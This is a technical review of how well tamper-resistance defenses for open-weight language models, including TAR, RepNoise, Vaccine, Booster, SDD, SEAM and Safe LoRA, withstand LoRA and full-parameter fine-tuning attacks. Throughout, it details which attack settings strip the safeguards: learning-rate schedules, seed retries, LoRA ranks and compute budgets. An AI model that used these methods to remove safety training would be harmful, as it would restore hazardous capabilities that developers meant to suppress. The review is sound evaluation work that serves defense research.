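Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR showed "varying robustness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning" and to some unfamiliar learning rates. The next table shows WMDP accuracy in percent from their chart of individual attacks. The means for the full-parameter attacks are calculated from the chart's whole numbers. The last column shows results for the same LoRA attacks against four other unlearning methods.

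| Field | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after full-parameter attacks: mean (range) | TAR after the two LoRA attacks | Other methods after the same LoRA attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 32 (24–61) | 68 and 62 | 69–72 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 26 (23–38) | 38 and 32 | 47–51 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 27 (24–36) | 36 and 34 | 43–46 |

In biology, the more successful of the two LoRA attacks recovered about 94% of the accuracy that TAR had removed, and the other recovered about 80%. After the more successful attack, accuracy was only 2 to 4 points lower with TAR than with the older unlearning methods, so "varying robustness" overstates how well TAR resisted it.

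TAR did better in the other two fields, where the LoRA attacks recovered between 19% and 54% of the lost accuracy. Its scores were at least 7 points lower than those of the older methods under the same attacks, so TAR arguably gave some protection against LoRA there.

That protection might not survive a better LoRA attack. The two LoRA attacks in each field both used rank 16 and differed only in learning rate, and the full-parameter attacks also used both rates. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so these runs may have learned more slowly than they could have. They undid the four other methods almost completely, but nobody tuned them to TAR.

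Some full-parameter attacks also worked against TAR. In biology, two that used a tenth of the usual learning rate reached 60% and 61%, and two that repeatedly lowered and reset the rate reached 53% and 52%. TAR's training had included only full-parameter attacks, but none like these. LoRA was still the most effective kind of attack in biology, and the only kind that ended above 30% every time in all three fields.

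These results are consistent with a defense that works best against attacks similar to those used to train it. An attack can differ, for example, by using LoRA or a different learning rate.

### How the average hides this

A long list of failed attacks can make a defense look strong even when an attacker has a method that works. Suppose that 24 full-parameter attacks all end at 30% and two LoRA attacks restore the undefended model's full 70.5%. The average is

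(24 × 30 + 2 × 70.5) / 26 ≈ 33.1%

A reader who saw only this figure would conclude that the defense had held, but anyone who used LoRA would have recovered everything.

The real biology results are close to this example. Leaving out the two LoRA attacks would lower the average by only about 2.5 points. With the same experiments, giving full-parameter and LoRA attacks equal weight as groups would raise the average to about 49%, and an attacker who tried every listed attack would keep the model that scored 68%.

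Qi and colleagues criticize the average for this reason. They examined the first version of the paper, which counted 28 biology attacks. Twenty of those fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings, and only two of the 28 used LoRA. The average therefore depends on how many variants of each attack the researchers happened to include. Averages can still help to compare defenses on an identical list, and TAR's was far lower than any rival's. But they are not estimates of what a determined attacker would achieve, because a determined attacker would not choose an attack at random.

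### Repeating the attacks on TAR

Qi and colleagues then re-tested the TAR team's released biology version, which the team had already corrected once. They used four of the original attacks, three full-parameter and one LoRA, and added two full-parameter attacks of their own. All six ran for 1,000 steps.

The LoRA attack is the easiest to interpret because it used the same text, learning rate, batch size, optimizer and number of steps as one of the full-parameter attacks, and differed only in using LoRA. Qi and colleagues found that it largely broke TAR, as the original results had already suggested. The matching full-parameter attack had reached only about 45% in the original paper. This is about as direct a comparison of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning as the work on TAR offers, though it covers only one field and one group of settings.

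The results of the full-parameter attacks depended heavily on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three original full-parameter attacks with five seeds. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Those results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack.

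An attacker whose run fails can try again. If one run in five succeeds, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Each attempt also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations for the full-parameter attack that has a LoRA counterpart, and 7.1 × 10¹⁷ for the LoRA one. At 150 trillion operations a second, these take about 99 and 79 GPU-minutes, so ten full-parameter attempts would need less than 17 GPU-hours.

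The same attacks also became more stable and generally more successful when Qi and colleagues used a popular fine-tuning library instead of the TAR team's own code. TAR seemed to depend on instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, so they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and reduced it later. This full-parameter attack consistently recovered most of the suppressed accuracy.

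They also used this gentler schedule to fine-tune the model on the harmless biology-related text that TAR's training was meant to leave unaffected. WMDP accuracy again largely recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had used text from the same source in two of their full-parameter attacks, with a constant learning rate and 500 steps, and accuracy ended at 24% in both. The model had therefore retained the knowledge after TAR, and whether fine-tuning made it accessible again depended on how the training was run.

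At 1,000 steps, a full-parameter attacker can also defeat TAR by repeating the run or choosing a better schedule, so TAR's weakness is not specific to LoRA.

TAR also has side effects that would discourage a developer from releasing a model trained with it. Before any attack, the corrected biology version scored 4.8% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 21.1% instead of 54.7%. It often answered simple biology questions with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, with its compliance rate on the SORRY-Bench test set rising from 22.2% to 32.2%. Some of TAR's resistance may therefore come from damage that an ordinary user would notice.

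### RepNoise

Qi and colleagues also re-tested Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defense Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has a similar aim to TAR's refusal version but does not simulate attacks. It trains a model to keep its performance on ordinary text, predict harmful answers badly, and make its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

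The original test code never shuffled its training examples, so every attack used them in the same order. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original tests, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. With the standard fine-tuning library, the attacks succeeded more consistently and the defended model became about as vulnerable as the undefended one.

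One reason may be that the original code implemented a weak attack. It trained the model to predict the question and the filler tokens that make all examples the same length, as well as the harmful answer, while Qi and colleagues' version trained only on the answer. Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the test questions appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to train and attack the model. They kept the same data for comparison, so this flaw affects their two re-tests equally.

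Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information.

RepNoise provides less evidence than TAR about whether resistance to one class of update carries over to the other, because that question arises only for a defense that first withstands one class of attack. Qi and colleagues defeated RepNoise with ordinary fine-tuning, and they list no LoRA settings for their attacks on it. Tamirisa and colleagues got a similar result with their five full-parameter attacks on refusals, which raised the success rate against a RepNoise model from 18.8% to 74.5%.

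### What the TAR team changed

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper after these findings and explained two faults.

The TAR team had preserved the model's abilities by training it on harmless conversations, but these contained a good deal of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. As a result, the first biology version could reveal this knowledge without any fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that its WMDP accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% when they put the questions in Llama 3's standard chat format and read the model's full answers. The TAR team then cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer had this weakness.

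The other fault was that a common software library had silently replaced the researchers' random seeds with its own default. The test attacks therefore presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training, which made the attacks easier to resist. In the first version of the paper, the TAR team had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. After correcting the seeds, they also found that results varied at 1,000 steps. They report that resistance was consistent for 500 steps under nearly all of their attacks, and the revised tables use attacks of that length, each averaged over three seeds.

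The biology average rose from 31.3% to 35.2% in the revision. The list of attacks also changed, from 28 to 26, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of the two corrections. The average for RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, rose from 57.7% to 64.9% in the same revision.

Limiting the claim to 500 steps is a fair response to much of the criticism about seeds, since Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for twice as long. But it does not address the LoRA results of 68% and 62%, which come from 500-step attacks in the revised paper. Averaging over three seeds also hides some of the variation that matters to an attacker. For example, a reported 43% could come from three similar runs, or from one that failed at 25% and two that reached 52%.

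In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning and found that it made tampering harder than with no safeguard, but that the same attack could succeed from one initialization and fail from another. LoRA's random starting values add a source of chance, so a single failed LoRA run is weak evidence that a defense resists LoRA.

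The TAR model that Che and colleagues attacked looks more resistant, since it scored only 36% after tampering. However, their LoRA attacks lasted at most a tenth as long as the ones that reached 68% and 62%, so longer attacks might still succeed. Hossain and colleagues have since also re-tested TAR in TamperBench.

### Could TAR also train against LoRA?

Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix the weaknesses they found. As evidence, they cite their patch for a different attack that had defeated earlier versions of TAR. That attack fine-tunes the model on harmless text, then on hazardous biology text. When TAR's training did not include the attack, two 500-step versions of it raised WMDP accuracy to 58.7% on average. Adding a 64-step version to the training reduced this average to 29.7%.

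The patch also helped against attacks it didn't target. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, a combined drop of about 252 percentage points. The two targeted attacks account for 58 of those points, so the other 24 fell by about 8 points each on average. This is the best reason to think that simulated attacks can teach a model to resist more than the specific attacks simulated.

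The benefit was not enough to stop LoRA, though. The two LoRA attacks returned this same patched model to 68% and 62%. The paper reports no version of TAR that included LoRA in its training, so the claim that a LoRA patch would be easy is still a hypothesis.

TAR's design doesn't rule out simulating LoRA attacks during training. After each simulated attack, the software could merge the adapters into the original matrices, which would give weights of the usual shape, then measure L₁ and adjust the original weights as it does now. Simulating LoRA should also take less memory than simulating full-parameter training, which matters because TAR already needed eight 80 GB GPUs for a model with 8 billion weights.

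The harder problem is that LoRA allows many different attacks. Attackers can change the rank, the learning rate and the choice of matrices, and each run starts from different random numbers. TAR's simulated biology attacks were all full-parameter, yet lowering the learning rate was enough for a full-parameter attack to reach 60%. This gives little assurance that training against a few LoRA attacks would protect a model from the others.

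Increasing tamper resistance may also reduce a model's general abilities. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on tamper resistance (λ₁) from 1 to 4, average accuracy after attack fell 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but MMLU accuracy outside biology fell 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Training against LoRA need not have the same tradeoff, since the earlier patch changed the mix of attacks, not the weight on resistance. But a LoRA patch would be convincing only if it worked at ranks and learning rates absent from its training, and if the model kept both its general abilities and its resistance to full-parameter attacks.

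## Do defenses tested with LoRA hold against full-parameter updates?

Defenses tested with LoRA mostly fail against full-parameter updates, but they also fail against strong LoRA attacks. When Hossain and colleagues re-tested seven defenses in TamperBench, none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Their published averages make it unlikely that any of these defenses, except possibly TAR, stops only one of the two types of update.

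Several of these defenses come from research on a different problem, in which a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's data. The tests used LoRA attacks much weaker than those an open-weight developer has to expect.

### Defenses for fine-tuning services

Some AI companies fine-tune and host models for customers, who upload the training examples. A customer who wants to remove the safeguards controls only the data, while the company chooses the type of update, the learning rate and the number of steps. The company can also screen the data, so a hostile customer has to hide harmful examples among harmless ones. If the company always trains with LoRA, a defense for its service only has to resist LoRA. Someone who downloads a model's weights makes all of these choices themselves.

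Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, designed a defense for such a service. They observed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the model's activations on the prompts used in its safety training, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. Vaccine prepares the model for these shifts during safety training. Write L(θ, ε) for the loss on safe answers when the weights are θ and the software adds a disturbance ε to the activations. The training looks for the θ that minimizes

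max L(θ, ε), over all ε of size ρ or less

Each training step makes two passes through the model. The first finds the perturbation that would raise the loss most, and the second adds it and trains the model to give the safe answer despite it.

Huang and colleagues used LoRA throughout to save computing resources. They trained a rank-8 adapter on safe answers, merged it into the model, and then trained a second rank-8 adapter on the customer's data. In the main test, on Llama 2 7B, the customer supplied 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. The model then gave unsafe answers to 46.4% of new harmful prompts on average, compared with 53.2% after ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful data, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. The team argues that such a high share is less common because a provider could detect it more easily, but someone attacking an open-weight model can train it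 on harmful data alone.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that disturbing all 32 layers of a model protected it less than disturbing roughly the first 20. After the attack, 23.8% of answers were unsafe with all layers disturbed, compared with 14.6% with the first 20. Their defense, T-Vaccine, trains and disturbs only a few layers at each step, chosen at random but favoring those where harmful examples produce large gradients. This reduces the memory needed to 23.5 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card. They used rank-8 LoRA for both the safety training and the attack. T-Vaccine cut unsafe answers from 30.9% to 15.0% when 10% of the attack data was harmful, and from 79.2% to 48.3% when 40% was.

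In both papers, the attack ran at one hundredth of the learning rate that the teams used for safety training. That rate is low for LoRA, although the attack ran for thousands of steps.

Liu and colleagues also report that T-Vaccine beat TAR by 4.3 percentage points on average. But Hossain and colleagues found that the version of TAR in T-Vaccine's code simulates only one training step per round, while the original simulates 64. The comparison therefore doesn't show that T-Vaccine is stronger than the original TAR.

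### Booster, SDD and SEAM

Booster, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also comes from work on fine-tuning services. It tries to make harmful examples less effective as training data. Write f(θ) for the loss on safe answers, h(θ) for the loss on harmful ones, and θ′ for the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Booster minimizes

f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ′)]

If the simulated step would lower the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the bracketed term equals 0.4, and training is designed to shrink it. The constant λ sets the weight of this reduction relative to giving safe answers. TAR simulates a whole attack and protects the model at the end of it, whereas Booster is designed only to slow the first step from the model's current state.

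Two other defenses aim to make an attack ruin the model. *SDD* (2025) trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Malicious fine-tuning is then supposed to lower the model's general ability so much that its harmful answers are useless. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents SEAM, which trains the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposing directions, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026).

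For example, suppose the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is −0.5. A step of size 0.1 down the harmful gradient lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1 and raises the loss on ordinary answers by about 0.05. After many such steps, the model should comply with harmful requests but do everything badly. SEAM computes these gradients over all the model's weights. A LoRA attack changes the weights in other directions, so SEAM needs to be tested against it separately.

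The table compares the updates used to build each defense with those used to test it. It includes TAR and Safe LoRA, which is discussed below.

| Defense | Updates used to build it | Updates used to test it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 | 46.4% unsafe answers on average, against 53.2% with ordinary safety training |
| T-Vaccine | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 | 19.8% unsafe answers on average, against 39.5% |
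| Booster | LoRA, in Hossain and colleagues' version | LoRA, in Hossain and colleagues' first check | StrongREJECT score of 0.03, against 0.18 undefended |
| SDD | probably full-parameter, given its very low learning rate | the paper's conclusion does not separate the two | marked loss of general ability after malicious fine-tuning |
| SEAM | gradients over all weights | the paper's conclusion does not separate the two | large loss of general ability after harmful fine-tuning |
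| Safe LoRA | none: it corrects LoRA updates after training | LoRA, rank 8 | harmfulness of about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| TAR | full-parameter | mostly full-parameter, with two LoRA attacks per field | WMDP biology accuracy of 35.2% on average, against 70.5% undefended |

These results are not comparable because the models, data and measures differ. For instance, T-Vaccine's average includes a test with 40% harmful data, while Vaccine's includes tests with at most 20%.

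*Self-Destructive Language Model* explicitly leaves to future research attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. This gap matters more here than the missing distinction between LoRA and full-parameter attacks. An attacker can carry out a simple version of such an attack by trying many settings and keeping a run that left general ability intact.

### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA, the method by Hsu and colleagues, is the clearest case of a defense tied to one update class. It takes a finished LoRA update and filters it before anyone uses the model. For each adapted matrix, it works as follows:

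1. It subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model that the developer trained from it. The difference, V, stands for what the developer's safety and instruction training changed.
2. It multiplies the LoRA update BA by the matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. It measures how similar the result is to the original update. If the similarity is below a threshold, it uses the filtered update, and otherwise it leaves the update alone.

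Hsu and colleagues describe this as projecting the update onto a safety-related subspace. They reason that updates that point far from V are likely the ones that damage refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, the filtered Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.055 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is safest. Llama 2 needed filtering in about 11% of its layers and Llama 3 in up to 35%.

The paper gives V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ as the exact projection. If V is square and has full rank, this formula produces the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The adapted matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, and there is no obvious reason for V to have a lower rank. The faster matrix C, which is not a projection, mostly keeps the parts of an update that lie in directions where the chat and base models differ strongly, and it dampens the rest. That may be enough to protect refusals, but the results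 don't show that the method has isolated a "safety subspace".

Nothing in steps 1 to 3 requires a low-rank update, so a company could apply Safe LoRA's filter to a full-parameter update, although the published tests don't show how well that would work. The more serious limit for open-weight models is that somebody has to run the filter after training. A business that wants to keep its model's refusals has a reason to run it, but an attacker will skip it, and the developer can't prevent this because Safe LoRA doesn't change the released weights. It therefore gives no protection against attackers who use either LoRA or full-parameter training.

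### Seven defenses re-tested

Hossain and colleagues re-tested only defenses that a developer can build into the weights before release. They chose Booster, SDD, T-Vaccine, TAR, CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune. CRL groups the model's internal representations of harmful prompts together, so that it can't give detailed answers to them. CTRL rewrites the training data into text that the model finds more predictable. RSN-Tune trains only the neurons that respond to harmful requests and are not important for other tasks. They applied each defense to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers, and attacked the resulting 21 models with the same searches over attack settings as before.

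Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the mean StrongREJECT score across the malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the mean from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

These means cover seven malicious attacks: two full-parameter attacks, one using harmful data in English and the other the same data in French, four LoRA attacks, and one that changes only the prompt's vectors. The means combine full-parameter and LoRA results, but they still limit how much the defense's effect can differ between the two. A fall of 0.04 in a mean of seven scores is a total of 0.28. If the two full-parameter attacks accounted for all of it, each would score 0.14 lower than on the undefended model, or roughly 0.7. If the four LoRA attacks accounted for all of it, each would score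 0.07 lower. The difference could exceed 0.14 only if the defense had also made some other attack more successful. A defense that stopped full-parameter fine-tuning, say by bringing both attacks down from 0.8 to 0.1, would have lowered the mean by 0.2.

By this reasoning, none of the four defenses gives strong protection against either class of attack. Booster was also tested directly against LoRA. The main LoRA attack scored at least 0.82 on all three models with Booster, compared with 0.83 on undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.81 on undefended Qwen3-8B. Booster therefore gave no useful protection against a strong LoRA attack, even though this version of it was trained with LoRA.

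TAR could have a larger gap between full-parameter and LoRA attacks. The mean fell by 0.06, or 0.42 in total across the seven attacks, so the two full-parameter attacks could each have dropped by 0.21 while the LoRA attacks didn't drop at all. That would fit a defense trained only against full-parameter attacks. But the mean would also fall by 0.06 if every attack dropped by that amount, so we can't tell from this result whether TAR has a gap.

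The SDD result is an especially direct test because the search discarded any run that lost more than 10% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. If harmful fine-tuning reliably ruined an SDD model, the remaining runs should have been harmless, but they were almost as harmful as those on an undefended model. The team had first repeated some of SDD's original tests, and the defense had worked as intended on small datasets. It resisted an attack with 10 examples, and attacks with 50 and 100 examples lowered the model's general ability. A larger dataset and 40 attempts were evidently enough to find settings that avoided this loss of ability.

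### Defenses that damage the model

Before any attack, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly below chance. The models often copied an example from the prompt instead of answering. The malicious attacks still reached a mean harmfulness score of at least 0.70. The 10% limit applies to the defended model's own score, so an attacker had almost no general ability left to preserve. The harmful answers may also have been less useful than their scores suggest.

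The original T-Vaccine paper gave little warning of this. Liu and colleagues measured usefulness by fine-tuning the model on a customer's task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and then testing its accuracy on that task. That makes sense for a service in which every customer fine-tunes the model. But people often use an open-weight model as released, so it has to work before anyone fine-tunes it. In the Vaccine paper, a model that had completed safety training but not the customer's fine-tuning classified only 17.6% of the film reviews correctly.

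In CTRL's case, the cause may be the training data or settings rather than the defense, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data mixture, without CTRL's rewriting, reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy to 3%.

Hossain and colleagues also attacked the TAR model released by Tamirisa and colleagues, which resisted much better than the version Hossain's team trained. After the malicious attacks, the released model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its worst (highest) score across all the attacks was about 0.76, which was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. The LoRA attack scored 0.83 on the undefended model, so its score on the released TAR model must have been at least 0.07 lower.

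But the released model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Missing answer letters explain only part of the gap, since accuracy rose to just 24% when another language model graded the responses for content. A developer could also limit misuse by releasing a less capable model, so resistance has little value when it reduces capability this much.

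### Could the re-test be unfair?

A defense can fail because it was implemented badly, so Hossain and colleagues checked most of their versions against an attack that the defense should handle. Their version of Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score of Llama 2 7B after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. CTRL lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.58 to 0.37. With T-Vaccine, 7% of answers were unsafe in a test where the original paper had reported 15%. TAR had a small effect even against the kind of attack it was designed for. On five attacks from its own paper, the average score was 0.717 with TAR and 0.760 without it.

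The evidence is weaker for two of the other defenses, RSN-Tune and SDD. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in the evaluators' checks, but its creators' own code showed none either. The evaluators trained SDD with a learning rate 40 times higher than the original because the original rate had little effect, so a supporter of SDD could object that they tested a different version. CRL is meant to defend against attacks on prompts and activations, so its failure against fine-tuning doesn't contradict its purpose.

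The default settings might also have been wrong for these models, since several of the defenses were designed for older models and weaker attacks. To test this, the team tuned Booster and the one-step version of TAR from T-Vaccine's code separately for each base model. They first searched for the strongest version of the weakened LoRA attack described earlier, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Then they tried 30 settings for each defense and kept the one that best resisted this attack. Finally, they searched for new attack settings against the tuned defenses, so the attacker could adapt too.

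The following scores are from the weakened attack, before and after adding a tuned defense:

| Model | Defense | Undefended | With tuned defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | one-step TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The first result is impressive, especially since the attacker had a second search. But without the limits on steps and harmful data, LoRA attacks scored at least 0.82 against both defenses on every model, tuned or not. The harmful-data limit was 2% of a 1,350-example dataset, or 27 examples, and an attacker with the weights can exceed both limits by training longer on more harmful data.

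Tuning usually reduced but did not eliminate the damage that defenses did to general ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the drop in MMLU-Pro score caused by Booster from 14 percentage points to 8. The starting score was about 45%, so the remaining drop is a relative loss of about 18%, which is more than TamperBench allows an attacker to cause.

The weakened attack is closer to what a fine-tuning service faces, and these results give a provider some reason to use Booster, at least on Qwen3-8B. But the tuned defenses were tested only against LoRA, so it is unknown whether Booster's 0.07 would hold under a full-parameter attack with the same limits.

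### Defenses aimed at both classes

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal propose a defense called AntiDote. They name full-parameter fine-tuning as the threat, but train the model against LoRA attacks. A second network learns to generate harmful LoRA weights for the current version of the model, and the model learns to resist them. This avoids the many-step attack that TAR simulates in every round. The generator may also find a wider variety of low-rank attacks than a developer would think to list. But resisting these attacks would not be evidence that the model can resist full-parameter fine-tuning.

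TAR remains the defense with the most published evidence on both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, including results from its creators, Qi and colleagues, Zhang, and TamperBench. None of this evidence shows a version of TAR that reliably resists either kind of fine-tuning without unacceptable drawbacks.

Resisting both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning would still not be enough to prevent harmful use. Kuo and colleagues showed in 2026 that attacks without any fine-tuning can get models protected by TAR or SEAM to comply with many harmful requests. They propose adding one such attack to the safety training. This can be combined with existing defenses and lowered the success rates of the attacks they studied by 10% to 20%, but many still succeed.

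## Why can a defense stop one kind of update and not the other?

Defenses make the harmful versions of a model harder for particular training runs to reach, but don't eliminate them. LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning usually take different paths from the same starting weights, so a defense can obstruct one path and leave the other open. Simple mathematics proves that this can happen. Experiments on undefended models show that the two methods change weights differently, but the claim that this difference explains the results for any particular defense, such as TAR, is still a conjecture.

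### Every LoRA update is also a full-parameter update

LoRA changes a matrix W by adding (α/r)BA, which is one of the many changes that full-parameter fine-tuning can make. A defense that made every full-parameter update harmless would therefore stop LoRA too.

No defense that leaves the model's architecture unchanged can meet that condition. Suppose a developer adds a defense to an existing model by changing one of its matrices from W₀ to W. Full-parameter fine-tuning can apply the update D = W₀ − W, which restores the undefended model. A model trained from scratch on filtered data has no earlier version to restore, but training the same architecture on unfiltered data would produce matrices of the same shapes, so some full-parameter update would turn the filtered model into the unfiltered one. Such a defense can therefore only make the harmful update hard to find.

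A fine-tuning test therefore shows the result of one search, run with the data, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and random seed that the tester chose. If the model stays safe, that run did not reach harmful weights within its budget. Twenty-four failed full-parameter attacks don't rule out a harmful low-rank update that none of them came near, even though full-parameter training could have produced it.

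### The first training step

Full-parameter and parameter-efficient training can diverge at the first step. Here G is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the whole matrix W, η is the learning rate and s is α/r. With plain gradient descent, full-parameter training changes W by −ηG.

LoRA trains B and A instead. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is sGAᵀ and the gradient for A is sBᵀG. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero. The first step therefore leaves A alone and sets B to −ηsGAᵀ. The resulting change in W is

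sBA = −ηs²GAᵀA

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation. Full fine-tuning and LoRA start with the same gradient G, but LoRA multiplies it by AᵀA, which keeps only the part along the r random input directions stored in A. If A's rows are perpendicular and equally long, LoRA with a rank of 16 keeps on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the gradient's squared size for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. The cosine similarity between the two methods' steps is then about 1/16, so the steps are nearly perpendicular.

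As a two-by-two example, let G = diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let A = [0, 1], s = 1 and η = 0.01. Full-parameter training changes W by diag(−0.1, −0.01), mostly along the first coordinate. AᵀA is diag(0, 1), so LoRA changes W by diag(0, −0.01), entirely along the second coordinate.

Now suppose a developer has trained a defense against simulated full-parameter attacks, and that it has flattened the loss where those attacks usually end up. Let u and v be the distances by which an attack has lowered the first and second diagonal entries. The attacker's loss is

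5 − 10u − v(1 − 10u)

until u reaches 0.1, and exactly 4 after that. At the start, the slopes match G. One full-parameter step takes u to 0.1, where the loss is 4 and has no slope in either direction, so the attack stalls. LoRA cannot change u. Its loss is 5 − v, which falls to zero in about 150 steps.

Whether the defense stops an attack depends on where the flat region is. If the defense had only removed the steep slope at the starting point, full-parameter training would have followed the second coordinate as well, and both attacks would have succeeded.

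This example shows that a defense can stop one method and not the other, but it does not describe TAR or any other real defense. A = [0, 1] is also an extreme choice, since a random A would usually include some of the first coordinate. Most attacks use a more complex optimizer than the one in this example, such as Adam, which adjusts each step for the size of recent gradients. Adam's first full-parameter step would move both entries equally, but full-parameter training would still reach the flat region after about ten steps, and LoRA would still avoid it.

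The formula also applies to defenses such as SEAM, which try to make an attack ruin the model. Suppose the gradient for harmful answers is diag(1, 1) and the gradient for ordinary answers is diag(−1.5, 0.5). A full-parameter step of η = 0.1 on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by about 0.2 and raises the ordinary loss by 0.1, as the defense intends. With the same A as before, a LoRA step lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and the ordinary loss by 0.05, so ordinary answers don't get worse. But averaged over random choices of A, a LoRA step also lowers the harmful loss and raises the ordinary loss. In a large model, most random choices of A should come close to that average, so this kind of defense should usually work against LoRA too, at least at the first step.

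### Different weight changes with similar effects

Two weight changes can be nearly perpendicular and still affect a model's answers similarly. For an input x, the full-parameter step changes the matrix's output by −ηGx, and the LoRA step changes it by −ηs²GAᵀAx. Projecting inputs onto the random directions in A roughly preserves the angles between them, so on text like the training data, the LoRA change in output is approximately a rescaled copy of the full-parameter change. The approximation improves as the rank rises.

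Drawing on work by Malladi and colleagues, Schulman and colleagues argue more generally that LoRA should learn in nearly the same way as full-parameter training for small amounts of fine-tuning, provided it adapts the layers that hold most of the weights. This may be why the two methods remove refusals about equally well from undefended models.

The argument covers only small changes, but a defense like TAR is designed to alter what happens over dozens of steps. By then, full-parameter and LoRA fine-tuning may have diverged in ways that matter. LoRA's path also becomes harder to predict after the first step, because matrix A starts to change once matrix B is no longer zero. According to *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *SDC-LoRA* found that LoRA updates can drift toward a model's strongest existing directions even when they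 start among the weakest.

How soon A changes depends on the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues point out that Adam moves each entry of A by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the lower of the two rates in TAR's LoRA tests, an entry would need about 400 steps to change by the average starting size of an entry, even if every step moved it the same way. This assumes the usual random start and 4,096 inputs. The attacks lasted 500 steps, so A may have stayed fairly close to its random start for most of the run at the lower rate. That run still recovered most of the biology knowledge. If A did stay close, 16 more or less arbitrary input directions per matrix were enough to recover that much.

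### The same learning rate is not the same attack

Tamirisa and colleagues' LoRA and full-parameter attacks share learning rates, but this does not make the comparison controlled, because a given rate has different effects in the two methods. Schulman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's was about 10 times that of full-parameter training. Preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero and LoRA learns slowly at first.

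*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found a roughly tenfold gap. The best LoRA learning rate was the same for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and it was 25 to 50 times higher than the rates in TAR's LoRA tests.

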